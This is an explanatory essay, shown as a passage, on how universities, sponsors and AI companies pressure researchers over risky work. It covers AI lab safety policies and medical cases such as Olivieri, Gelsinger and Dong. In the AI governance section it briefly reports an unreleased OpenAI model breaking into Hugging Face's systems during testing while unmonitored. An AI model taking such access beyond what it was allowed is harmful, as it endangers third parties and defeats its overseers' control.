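# Institutional pressure on researchers to deploy risky work, and how it shapes safety decisions

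## Who decides whether risky research goes ahead

Institutional pressure is an organisation's use of money, deadlines, careers or authority to change a researcher's decision without new evidence about the risk. It matters most in work that can hurt people who have no say in it, such as drug trials, experiments on dangerous microbes, spaceflight and the training of powerful AI systems. Researchers usually know the hazards best, but they seldom make the final decision on whether a project goes ahead, because other people set their budgets and deadlines and decide whether they are promoted.

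### The chain of decision in a university

A university's line of authority runs from the researcher through the department head, the dean and the president to the board of trustees. Outside that line, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews research on human subjects, and a biosafety committee reviews work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have combined from different sources.

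The ethics committee has a veto. Under the regulations that HHS, the US health department, enforces, university officials may block a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the same limit for research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. The committee can also suspend a study that breaks the committee's conditions or has led to unexpected serious harm. How well the veto works depends on the committee's members, and in one case HHS determined that those present at an ethics committee's meetings lacked the expertise to review the research in front of them.

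Biosafety review depends partly on the people it is meant to check. According to training slides from the University of Oregon, the institution's biosafety committee must approve all research that falls under the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but the lead researcher determines whether a project falls under them. NIH's *IBC Self Assessment Tool* (2009) recommends that a senior official of the institution appoint the committee's members. This arrangement can give influence over the review to a researcher who may be in a hurry and an official who may want the grant.

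### The chain of decision in an AI company

In an AI company, the decision passes from the research team to a safety team, then to the chief executive and finally the board. Most large developers have written safety policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, these policies share features that include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. They differ in who makes the final decision.

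At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides whether risky work goes ahead, according to the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group first studies the test results for a new model and recommends what to do. The decision-maker may then accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. The committee sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee's remit covers safety practices across OpenAI, including the for-profit company.

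At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two people make this decision. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its experts draft a report on the risks and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment follows. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose task is to protect the company's public purpose. They need explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose.

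Neither company gives its safety experts the ethics committee's power to stop a release, but OpenAI has come closer to giving them that power over training. Under guidelines it published in September 2026, someone must look for flaws in the safety argument for a training run and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then each hold a veto, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. One veto is enough, so the head of safety can stop a run without the research leaders' agreement. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

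### Four decisions that pressure can move

An organisation makes several separate decisions that are often grouped together as "deployment": whether to build a system, use it internally, release it and publish a warning about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows nearly the same division, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a part on disclosing incidents.

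The decision to build used to get the least scrutiny. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models at its "Critical" level, those that bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. At the level below, "High", safeguards have to be in place before deployment, so a team can build the model first. OpenAI has since called for earlier scrutiny. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company's post introducing the September guidelines, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

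A safety review tied to public release can miss internal deployment, since staff may use a system for months before any customer does. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, therefore surveyed companies on whether outside evaluators had finished their tests before or after broad internal deployment. Anthropic's policy covers internal use, but partly after the fact. Once the company determines that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

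Customers, launch dates and revenue matter most when a company decides whether to release a system. Publishing a warning is a separate decision, because a company can stop a dangerous project without saying why. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarise its published results, for example to protect intellectual property. Anthropic allows itself redactions on similar grounds but promises to disclose that each one exists.

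### Telling pressure from legitimate direction

Deans and executives are supposed to direct research, which includes choosing between projects, setting priorities and ending work that costs too much. A decision deserves suspicion when it changes but the evidence about the risk does not.

By contrast, OpenAI had evidence before it paused training in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, also cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI put its largest training run on hold and paused about two weeks of other training.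 OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which took roughly 20% more computing power. Orders from above changed the researchers' plans a great deal that month, but by the test they were direction rather than pressure.

A positive result does not prove that the decision was wrong, since managers may rightly overrule an overcautious researcher. A researcher who would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a cure has personal reasons to ask for one more study. A good manager can answer the researcher's argument by pointing to a flaw in it or a benefit it leaves out, and then sign the decision personally. Using the researcher's contract or budget to obtain a different risk assessment is not a legitimate way to overrule them, even if the project then turns out well.

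Delay also hurts patients waiting for a treatment, as well as shareholders, and a slower laboratory may lose ground to a more careless one. Anthropic relied on this last point when it substantially rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

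The test is hard to apply here. Rivals' actions affect the total risk, so the argument is at least about risk. But Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened a commitment based on a forecast. Whether that looks like a reasonable response to risk or a result of competition depends on whether the reader finds the forecast convincing.

### A simple model of the decision

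The conflict between an institution and everyone else does not require bad people. It follows from who pays for an accident. Let G be the gain from going ahead, p the probability of harm, H the size of the whole harm, and s the share of it that the institution itself would bear, through damages, lost business or its own injured staff. An institution that looks only at its own account goes ahead if

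G > p × s × H.

Society should compare the gain with the whole expected harm, p × H. For example, a hypothetical project might offer a gain of $100 million and carry a 1% chance of a $50 billion harm, of which the institution would bear $2 billion, or 4%.

| | Institution | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $100 million | $100 million |
| Harm, if it happens | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected harm at 1% | $20 million | $500 million |
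| Expected result | +$80 million | −$400 million |
| Probability at which going ahead stops paying | 5% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the institution gains by going ahead at any risk between 0.2% and 5%, while society loses. The example assumes that the institution's gain is the only one. A good drug or a useful AI model also benefits its users, and if those benefits added more than $400 million, society should want the project too.

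The same arithmetic applies to delay. Suppose a further safety test would cost $30 million in lost time and halve the probability of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The test would save society $250 million in expected harm, more than eight times its cost, but it would save the institution only $10 million, so the institution skips it. If the test would lower the probability only to 0.95%, society would save $25 million, which is less than the test costs. A manager would then be right to refuse the test, even though it would make the project safer, as the researcher asking for it claims.

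### Three ways pressure acts

Pressure can change what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose. If a sponsor threatens to withdraw $50 million of other funding unless the work proceeds, the institution's gain from proceeding rises from $100 million to $150 million, while the danger stays the same. The effect on a single person can be much stronger. A researcher whose contract is up for renewal may lose a career by objecting, but would bear almost none of the harm caused by giving in. OpenAI's September guidelines change personal incentives in favor of safety. 卜 reports that the company is making responsibility for safety part of performance reviews, and that the senior leaders in charge of a training run answer directly for its safety argument.

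Institutional pressure can also change the estimate of the risk. In the example, the institution stops at an estimate of 6% and goes ahead at 4%, and few risk estimates are precise enough to tell those two apart. Pressure can lower the estimate without anyone lying, because an earlier deadline means fewer tests, which find fewer problems. Much also depends on whether researchers must prove that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It gives no probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable, and leaves that to judgment. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, so the burden was to prove that a model was safe.

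People can also underestimate risk without being pressured to. The monitoring that might have caught the Hugging Face break-in was not running on the model responsible. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That was a serious mistake, but nothing in his account suggests that anyone pressured the people who made it.

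An executive who cannot sway a reviewer can instead assign the review to someone else. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was a member (Fortune, 2024), so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee within months. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that in July 2026 the company planned to replace its head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety. Combining the roles could weaken safety, because one person now weighs it against research progress, or strengthen it, because that person has the authority to stop the research.

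### What counts as evidence

Official inquiries, such as the one into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, give the fullest picture, because investigators can demand documents and question everyone involved. Witnesses who testify under oath can be punished for lying, though each still gives only one side. Surveys can cover ordinary cases that never became scandals, but they depend on what people or companies choose to report about themselves. Experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can put some volunteers under pressure and not others, but the stakes are far lower than in a real launch. Written policies show little beyond who is supposed to decide, so they are weak evidence of who actually made a decision.

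Press reports are often the only source on recent events at AI companies, and many rely on unnamed staff. Such reports can be accurate but impossible to check. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to an updated story, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The two accounts may describe the same reshuffle in different words.

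Apart from surveys and experiments, this evidence over-represents disasters and public disputes. Governments open inquiries after people die. Reporters hear about a dispute when someone resigns over it, as the safety researcher Jan Leike did in 2024 when he accused OpenAI of neglecting safety for "shiny products", or when a board removes its chief executive, as OpenAI's did for a few days in 2023. Cases leave no record when a researcher gives in to pressure and nothing goes wrong, or objects and quietly gets more time.

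Suppose, for illustration, that managers press researchers to go ahead with 200 of 1,000 risky projects, and that disaster follows in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. There would be twelve disasters, four of them after pressure. Inquiries into the twelve would describe the pressure in those four cases in detail, but they could not show that it had doubled the risk, because they would not count the 196 projects where managers pressed and nothing went wrong.

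## How university leaders put pressure on researchers

University leaders can put pressure on a researcher without giving an order, because they control most of what the researcher needs to do the work. Deans and presidents also have their own interests in the research, such as a share of the grant or the goodwill of a donor. These interests can bring them into conflict with a researcher who wants to stop a project or publish a warning.

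### What deans and presidents control

Deans and department heads recommend people for appointment and promotion, so a researcher on a short contract needs their support every few years. A professor with tenure has less to fear, because a university can end this permanent post only for serious cause. But a dean still influences who gets laboratory space and staff, and a professor who loses a laboratory can lose years of work while keeping the title and salary. In Toronto in 1999, hospital administrators cut off the telephone, voice mail and pager of the blood specialist Nancy Olivieri while she was working abroad, and later took away space that she and her staff used for research. These details come from *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by three professors whom the Canadian Association of University Teachers appointed to investigate her case.

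Grants give the dean a financial interest in the project. Many include overhead, which the university keeps to pay for buildings and administration. If a $3 million grant includes $1 million of overhead and the researcher stops the study early, the dean may have to find that $1 million elsewhere, even if there was a good reason to stop.

Large donations matter more to presidents. A grant pays for one study, but a gift may pay for a building that much of the university is waiting for, and the donor can withdraw at any time before signing. A researcher who angers the donor can therefore hurt colleagues who have nothing to do with the study, and some of them may also want the researcher to keep quiet. *Even Academic Research Is Subject to Political Influence*, a conference abstract, describes administrators at a public university who took a corporate donor's side and accused their faculty members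 of research misconduct. The vice president of research had approved the contract for the work, including overhead, but later claimed in public that the university had received no overhead and that this was therefore not "university" research. The abstract names neither the university nor the company, which makes the account hard to check.

Some universities own shares in companies that their professors have founded. In 1980 a Harvard professor offered the university a block of stock in a start-up, and Derek Bok, then Harvard's president, turned it down. Bok explained in *Institutional Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Universities* (2013), a Harvard Law School symposium report, that if Harvard owned part of the company, the company's profits might influence decisions about the professor's promotion, salary and office space, or make the university slower to enforce its rules on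 secrecy and outside work. He added that people would suspect Harvard of being unfair even if it stayed fair.

Many universities have since accepted such shares, and Bok now thinks that in most cases nobody has shown that they harm academic work. Professors with start-ups continue to publish and be cited, and he sees little evidence of favouritism or of exploited graduate students. This is somewhat reassuring about the quality of research, but citation counts would not reveal whether a dean had overlooked a danger. The risk depends largely on how the university holds its stake. Bok saw no significant risk in a Harvard Medical School fund that used outside investors' money and kept its investments secret even from the university's top officials, but he did see a significant risk at another university, which had put about 30% of its endowment into a single company.

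Prestige influences university leaders even when no payment is involved. A famous recruit attracts grants and press coverage, and the leaders who hired the recruit have their own judgment to defend if colleagues later raise doubts.

### When the university has the conflict of interest

A researcher who owns shares in a company and tests its drug has a personal conflict of interest. The university can require the researcher to disclose the shares, sell them or hand the trial to someone else. These rules can fail. The Nation reported that Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University studied 210 journals that required authors to disclose such interests and found that 142 of them did not publish a single disclosure in 1997.

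An institutional conflict of interest is harder to manage, because the university that should enforce the rules has a financial stake in the outcome. A task force of the Association of American Medical Colleges defined it as any financial interest of the institution or its officials that might affect, or reasonably appear to affect, how the institution conducts, reviews or oversees research. The Institute of Medicine's 2009 definition covers gifts and grants from companies as well as patents and shares. It also describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, so a university president can have one without having done anything wrong.

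A dean can take a decision away from a researcher who has a conflict of interest, but a university president answers only to the trustees. Speakers at the Harvard symposium agreed that trustees were not necessarily the best overseers, since they may have conflicts too. Ethics committees do not usually review conflicts of interest.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tries to keep money from influencing its decisions. An investment company outside the academic administration manages its endowment, and officers and trustees stay out of decisions in which they may appear to have an interest. Claude Canizares, then MIT's vice president for research, told a symposium that MIT had turned down lucrative sponsorships to keep its independence. But he conceded that the wish to please a sponsor or donor was much harder to control. MIT has an easier task than many universities because it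 has no medical school and does not run clinical trials of drugs.

### Nancy Olivieri at the University of Toronto

Olivieri worked at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and was a professor at the University of Toronto. Her patients had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease that requires regular transfusions, which cause iron to build up slowly in the heart and liver. The standard treatment for the buildup was an onerous infusion, and Olivieri hoped to replace it with deferiprone, a drug that patients could swallow. Canada's Medical Research Council turned down her application for a larger trial and suggested a programme that required an industrial partner. In 1993 the Canadian drug maker Apotex became her sponsor.

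By early 1996 Olivieri's data showed that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this and opposed telling the patients. The chair of the hospital's ethics committee sided with Olivieri and directed her to revise the consent forms. She submitted the new forms on May 20. Four days later Apotex ended both of her Toronto trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

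The first pressure therefore came from the sponsor and concerned the decision to publish a warning. University leaders failed mainly by leaving her to face it. The dean of medicine, Arnold Aberman, asked Apotex's president in June 1996 to stop the threats. The threats continued, and Aberman received copies of four more warning letters that year. The inquiry found no evidence that he then protested formally or asked the university's president for help.

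Olivieri warned patients and regulators anyway, with help from lawyers at the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors. In 1997 she identified a second possible risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and warned people about that too. But the threats did lead her, on her lawyers' advice, to withdraw a conference abstract about the drug's risks. She resubmitted it only after learning that an Apotex employee would present favourable results from the same trials.

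Meanwhile the university wanted money from Apotex. The two had been discussing a major donation since 1991, and in the spring of 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. The gift would help pay for a $92 million research centre. A federal foundation would contribute $25.6 million, but only if the university found matching funds, so losing Apotex's $20 million could have cost the university up to $45.6 million.

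It is less certain whether the donation explains the weak support for Olivieri. The inquiry called it "an important unanswered question" why the university had not used its full resources to protect her. Jonathan Marks, a bioethicist who had represented Olivieri in a European court, went further at the Harvard symposium and said that the inquiry had linked the failure partly to the donation. An earlier review commissioned by the hospital suggested that its managers' inaction might be explained by a quarrel they were already having with Olivieri over plans to move sickle cell patients to regional hospitals. Hospital leaders also declined to take part in the Apotex gift in 1998, citing the controversy over the drug, so they were probably not trying to protect the gift.

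Better evidence of the donor's influence is a letter that the university's president, Robert Prichard, wrote to Canada's prime minister in 1999 at Apotex's request. Prichard asked for a delay to new drug patent rules and warned that the rules could cost the university the gift. He later apologised and said he had been wrong to intervene. The letter shows that the prospect of a donation could change what a president did, although it concerned drug patents rather than patient safety.

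In December 1998, the University of Toronto (1998) maintained that its dean, Aberman, had "successfully intervened" to get Olivieri's data released and that her contract with Apotex had violated university policy. The inquiry rejected both claims because Apotex had never agreed to the disclosure, and university policy had since 1975 allowed sponsors to withhold results for a year after a project ended. Aberman said in his own defence that Olivieri had not asked him for help with the dispute between June 1996 and August 1998. He also deserves credit for twice persuading Apotex to resume supplying the drug to patients who wanted to stay on it.

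CAUT represents professors, so there is reason to read its inquiry critically, although the inquiry's three members worked unpaid and insisted on independence. Claude Daley, a professor at Memorial University of Newfoundland, attacked the inquiry in a letter titled *Olivieri Report Deemed One-Sided, Anti-Business*. He argued that Olivieri also had obligations to her colleagues and to Apotex, and should have tried harder to persuade them. Daley has a point about the contract, which limited publication, since Olivieri herself called signing it a "very, very naïve mistake".

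The argument is much weaker when applied to the warning. The ethics committee's chair had agreed with Olivieri, and patients cannot give informed consent if nobody tells them about a suspected danger. The dispute was partly about the burden of proof, and she needed only a reasonable basis for her concern, not proof that the drug was failing. Apotex could therefore have been right about deferiprone, which European regulators granted a restricted licence in 1999, and still wrong to silence her.

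In January 1999, against Prichard's advice, the hospital removed Olivieri as director of her clinical programme without letting her answer the charges. It also ordered her and three supporters not to discuss their concerns in public. Faculty associations and scientists from Oxford and Harvard intervened, and within three weeks Prichard had used his influence as president to negotiate an agreement that protected her, more than two and a half years into the dispute. Olivieri regained authority over her patients' care, and the hospital promised to cover her costs if Apotex sued and the doctors' association refused to pay.

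In 2000 the hospital referred new allegations against her to Ontario's medical regulator. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) records that she was exonerated. In 2001 the university announced that it and its hospitals would ban contract clauses that could stop researchers from disclosing risks.

### Jesse Gelsinger at the University of Pennsylvania

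Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a fairly mild form of an inherited liver disorder and controlled it with a strict diet and dozens of pills a day. He joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) to help people with more severe forms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Researchers gave him a modified virus carrying a corrected gene. The virus set off an immune reaction, and he died in September 1999, less than a week after the treatment.

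James Wilson, the director of Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, had founded Genovo, a biotechnology company that stood to gain if the research succeeded. Genovo also provided much of the institute's funding, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gelsinger Family and University Settle* reported. A failed trial could therefore reduce both the value of Wilson's shares and the institute's budget.

Penn had known about Wilson's interest in Genovo from the start. According to *Case study 1*, a teaching page on research ethics, the university set up two committees to monitor his dealings with the company, and the terms of his appointment required him to give up royalties. He kept shares, which Penn's internal documents implicitly valued at about $28.5 million to $33 million. A newspaper later put the figure at $13.5 million, and Wilson has said he made much less. The safeguards addressed his own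 conflict of interest, but the committees answered to a university that also benefited from Genovo's money.

Who pressed whom is much less clear here than in Toronto. Gelsinger's family sued several people, including William Kelley, the former medical dean who had recruited Wilson, but Kelley was no longer a defendant when the parties settled. The research team apologised for failing to communicate properly with regulators but defended its decision to include Gelsinger, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999).

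The federal government alleged that the institutions and researchers in the Gelsinger case had made false statements and claims between July 1998 and September 1999. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac reported that Penn paid $517,496 to settle, a children's hospital in Washington paid $514,622, and three investigators accepted restrictions on their clinical research. Penn and its researchers did not admit the allegations and maintained that they had acted lawfully, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*.

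Because of the settlements, nobody ever examined the regulator's original charges in detail. The legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson, in *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*, argued that the terms may reflect the power of federal investigators as much as the strength of their case. The financial conflict was real, but nobody has proved that it changed a decision about safety. A team with no shares might have made the same mistakes out of ambition or hope for a cure. James Wilson stayed at Penn for more than twenty years, then left to take leading roles in two companies he had co-founded, according to the Penn Center for Innovation's *Dr. James Wilson takes on roles in two new companies spun out*.

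### Paolo Macchiarini at the Karolinska Institute

At the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, the pressure came mostly from prestige. In 2010 the institute recruited Paolo Macchiarini, a celebrated surgeon who wanted to replace damaged windpipes with artificial ones seeded with the patient's own stem cells. He operated on three patients at the neighbouring Karolinska University Hospital in 2011 and 2012, and all three eventually died. Sten Heckscher, a former senior judge who led the institute's external inquiry, found in 2016 that its leaders had hired Macchiarini despite very negative references.

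Four doctors at the hospital reported Macchiarini in 2014 for misrepresenting his results. An outside investigator, Bengt Gerdin, concluded in May 2015 that Macchiarini had committed scientific misconduct, but that August the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, cleared him. Hamsten resigned in February 2016, after a television documentary about the operations. The hospital had stopped the transplants long before Hamsten cleared Macchiarini, so the decision mattered mainly to surgeons and patients elsewhere who might trust his published results.

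In 2018 the institute reversed its finding and held Macchiarini and six co-authors responsible for misconduct. One of the six, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, was among the four doctors who had reported Macchiarini. The institute reasoned that reporting a problem does not release an author from responsibility for a paper. This is a defensible rule about authorship, but it gives the people best placed to expose a false paper a reason to keep quiet. In 2023 a Swedish appeal court convicted Macchiarini of gross assault against the three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

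### How common the pressure is

Patricia Tereskerz and colleagues at the University of Virginia mailed a survey to 1,548 researchers at the 33 US universities with the most research funding, and published the results in March 2009. About 48% of the medical and nursing researchers replied, including 528 from medical schools. To encourage honesty, the team asked respondents what they knew firsthand about their departments and institutions rather than about their own misconduct. According to UVA Health, 231 respondents had industry funding and answered questions about what their sponsors had asked of them.

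| Request from a sponsor | Share of the 231 |
|---|---|
| Delay publication | 13% |
| Tailor a presentation to favour the sponsor's product | nearly 8% |
| Keep the research secret | 7% |
| Withhold results from publication | 4% |

Pressure was more common among researchers who depended most on industry money. Of 80 researchers who had several kinds of industry support and rated it very or extremely important, 28% had received at least one request to withhold, delay, improve or hide results. Of the 173 respondents who answered about industry-funded colleagues, 15 knew of a case at their institution where sponsorship had compromised the well-being of research participants. They described 40% of these cases as significant or serious.

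These numbers cannot show the rate of harm, because several respondents may have known about the same case, and more than half of the people surveyed did not reply. Sponsors may also make more requests of researchers with more contracts, without putting more pressure on them over each contract. Most importantly, the questions were about companies, so the results do not show how often deans or presidents apply pressure. A dean's influence would be harder to measure with a survey, since a researcher who loses laboratory space may never learn why.

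After critics accused University of Calgary administrators of favouring Enbridge, a pipeline company and donor, two reviews reached different conclusions. One asked whether administrators had broken university policies. The other, by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), concluded that some of their actions looked harmless individually but together infringed academic freedom, according to Global News' *Teachers association charges conflict of interest at University of Calgary over Enbridge*. A survey that asked only about broken rules would miss this kind of pressure.

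### What carries over to AI research

In the Toronto, Philadelphia and Stockholm cases, researchers gave patients experimental treatments, and university or hospital leaders had authority over those researchers. Companies train the most powerful AI models and decide when to release them, so a dean usually has little say over a release. The medical cases are more relevant to a professor who finds a fault in a company's model while the university is hoping for money from that company. They are not evidence that a dean has ever pressed for the release of a dangerous AI system.

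The comparison with AI research is closest when a researcher depends on a company for the thing being studied. Apotex stopped supplying deferiprone twice in 1996, and each time Olivieri's patients had to wait while the dean negotiated. An AI company that lends a university computing power, or lets its researchers test an unreleased model, has similar power. It doesn't need to threaten anyone, because it can decline to renew the arrangement. Olivieri had an independent supply for her first study, when a chemist at her university made the drug. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that anyone can download, if the university can afford the computers to run it.

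When a company supports a whole department, many researchers come to depend on it. In 1998 Berkeley, a campus of the University of California, accepted $25 million for basic research from Novartis, a drug company, which in return got the first right to negotiate licences on about a third of one department's work. Some faculty members and students said the department had lost its objectivity, while others thought the deal was good for science. An AI company that supplied most of a computer science department's computing power could gain similar influence without owning any of the results.

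A university that owns shares in an AI start-up would face the problem that Bok described in 1980. The problem might even be worse because, unlike drug companies, software start-ups usually don't need a regulator's licence to sell their products. If the university overlooked a danger, there might be no later check to catch it.

Some research centres that take technology companies' money try to limit its influence. Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society had a $7 million budget in 2012, most of it from organisations with a potential interest in the issues it studied. William Fisher, who chaired the centre, told the Harvard symposium that companies had to give their money as unrestricted gifts, with no promised results, and that the centre disclosed every donation. Such rules stop a donor from buying a particular finding, but a centre that wants another gift still has a reason to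 avoid offending the donor.

### The protection that tenure gives

A university researcher may still be freer than a company employee. Olivieri published her findings on deferiprone in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998, while Apotex's threats were still in force, and she could appeal to a university that had promised to protect her academic freedom. A company employee who published confidential test results could expect to lose the job and might have no such promise to rely on. David Kern, Brown University's director of occupational medicine, found a new lung disease among workers at a local company's plant. The company and his own university both pressed him not to publish, according to The Nation, but like Olivieri, he did. The US Centers for Disease Control officially recognised the disease in 1997.

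This freedom can be expensive. In the 1999 agreement, the hospital promised Olivieri up to $150,000 for legal and other costs she had already run up that the doctors' association did not cover. Junior researchers rarely have tenure or that kind of support. Some of the research fellows on her trials depended on Apotex for their salaries. After the trials ended, they worked for her colleague Gideon Koren, who also had Apotex funding, and in 1997 they co-authored abstracts that described the drug as effective and safe. They had much more to lose than a professor if they disagreed, though their funding does not prove that they wrote anything they did not believe.

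## How sponsors and customers control results and uses

Much of a sponsor's control over research comes from the contract, which the researcher signs before there are any results, as Olivieri did with Apotex. Customers can apply similar pressure once the technology exists, when they want its developer to drop limits on how they may use it.

### What a contract can give the sponsor

Five kinds of contract clause affect who learns about a risk. An ownership clause makes the data the sponsor's property. A prior-review clause gives the sponsor time to read a manuscript before the researcher submits it, and a publication clause may allow the sponsor to delay the paper further or forbid it. A confidentiality clause limits what the researcher may tell others, and a termination clause lets the sponsor stop paying, often at short notice.

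Each clause has an ordinary commercial purpose, but together they can keep a safety warning from getting out. Suppose a company is testing a drug on 400 patients, 40 at each of ten hospitals, and the researcher at one hospital finds liver damage in three of her patients. If 2% of such patients would develop the damage without the drug, there is about a 5% chance that her hospital would see three or more cases by chance alone. The probability that at least one of the ten hospitals would see that many is 37%. To find out whether the drug is to blame, she needs the results from the other 360 patients, which belong to the company.

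The company declines to share them, so she writes a paper about her own 40 patients and submits it for prior review. After 60 days the company replies, correctly, that three cases prove very little, and asks for another 90 days to file a patent. Meanwhile, she is not allowed to ask the researchers at the other nine hospitals whether they have seen the same thing. If the company ends the trial for business reasons, her evidence will stay at three cases. All of this can happen without anyone lying or falsifying data, and without the company having a right to forbid publication.

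### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), signed a contract that did include a veto. In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked her to compare its drug Synthroid with three competing preparations. Synthroid, a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people with an underactive thyroid, dominated a market worth $600 million a year. Dong had published a letter favourable to Synthroid the year before, and both sides expected the new study to favour it too. The fullest account of what followed is Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA).

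Under the contract, Dong could not publish her data without Flint's written consent. The University of California prohibited such vetoes and allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if it wanted to file a patent. But the university did not yet require a central office to check these contracts, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

By the end of 1990 she had found that all four preparations were bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbed the hormone from each at about the same rate and to the same extent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed flaws and complained to the university's chancellor, all the vice chancellors and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and in August 1994 UCSF told Boots that there was no reason to suppress the paper.

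JAMA accepted it and planned to publish it on January 25, 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before. One university lawyer had reassured her that such clauses had never prevented publication, but a new one told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. The evidence about the drug had not changed, but Boots was about to sell its drug business and the university feared a large claim for damages. The chemical company BASF bought the business that March for $1.4 billion.

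Gilbert Mayor, a Boots employee who had monitored the study, and two colleagues then published a reanalysis of Dong's data in a journal of which Mayor was an associate editor. They reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the people who had done the study. Dong's paper came out only in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the dispute and the Food and Drug Administration had accused Boots, by then called Knoll, of misbranding Synthroid.

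Knoll apologised for blocking the paper but still called the study poorly designed, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported. Knoll's president had earlier claimed that he was protecting millions of patients from a flawed study. Rennie was JAMA's deputy editor and had watched the journal lose a paper it had accepted, so he was not a neutral witness. He did concede, in the company's favour, that although the preparations gave similar average readings on an important long-term measure, individual patients' readings differed, which could matter to someone switching brands. That variation was a good reason to publish a criticism alongside the study, as JAMA eventually did.

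Dong's team estimated that Americans would save $356 million a year if half of levothyroxine prescriptions were for the generic form. At that rate, the delay after January 1995 would have cost them nearly $800 million, although prescriptions would not have changed immediately. Knoll had to bear some of the cost. The Daily Bruin (1997) reported that the company had reached a tentative settlement with a group of plaintiffs.

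Fear of losing money also affected people who had signed no agreement. The American Thyroid Association, a professional society, received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll. Its members debated asking the company to allow publication and narrowly voted not to.

Rennie argued that UCSF should have asked a judge to rule on the clause. He doubted that the company would have sued over a published paper, because a lawsuit would have brought it bad publicity. UCSF never tested his view, so nobody knows whether he was right.

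### James Kahn and the AIDS drug

In a later dispute, UCSF sided with its researcher James Kahn, an AIDS specialist who led a three-year trial of Remune, a drug meant to strengthen the immune systems of people with HIV. Immune Response Corporation, a small Californian company, sponsored the trial, which enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 US sites. An independent monitoring board ended it in May 1999 because the drug had shown no clinical benefit and was unlikely to, according to Morton in *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access*.

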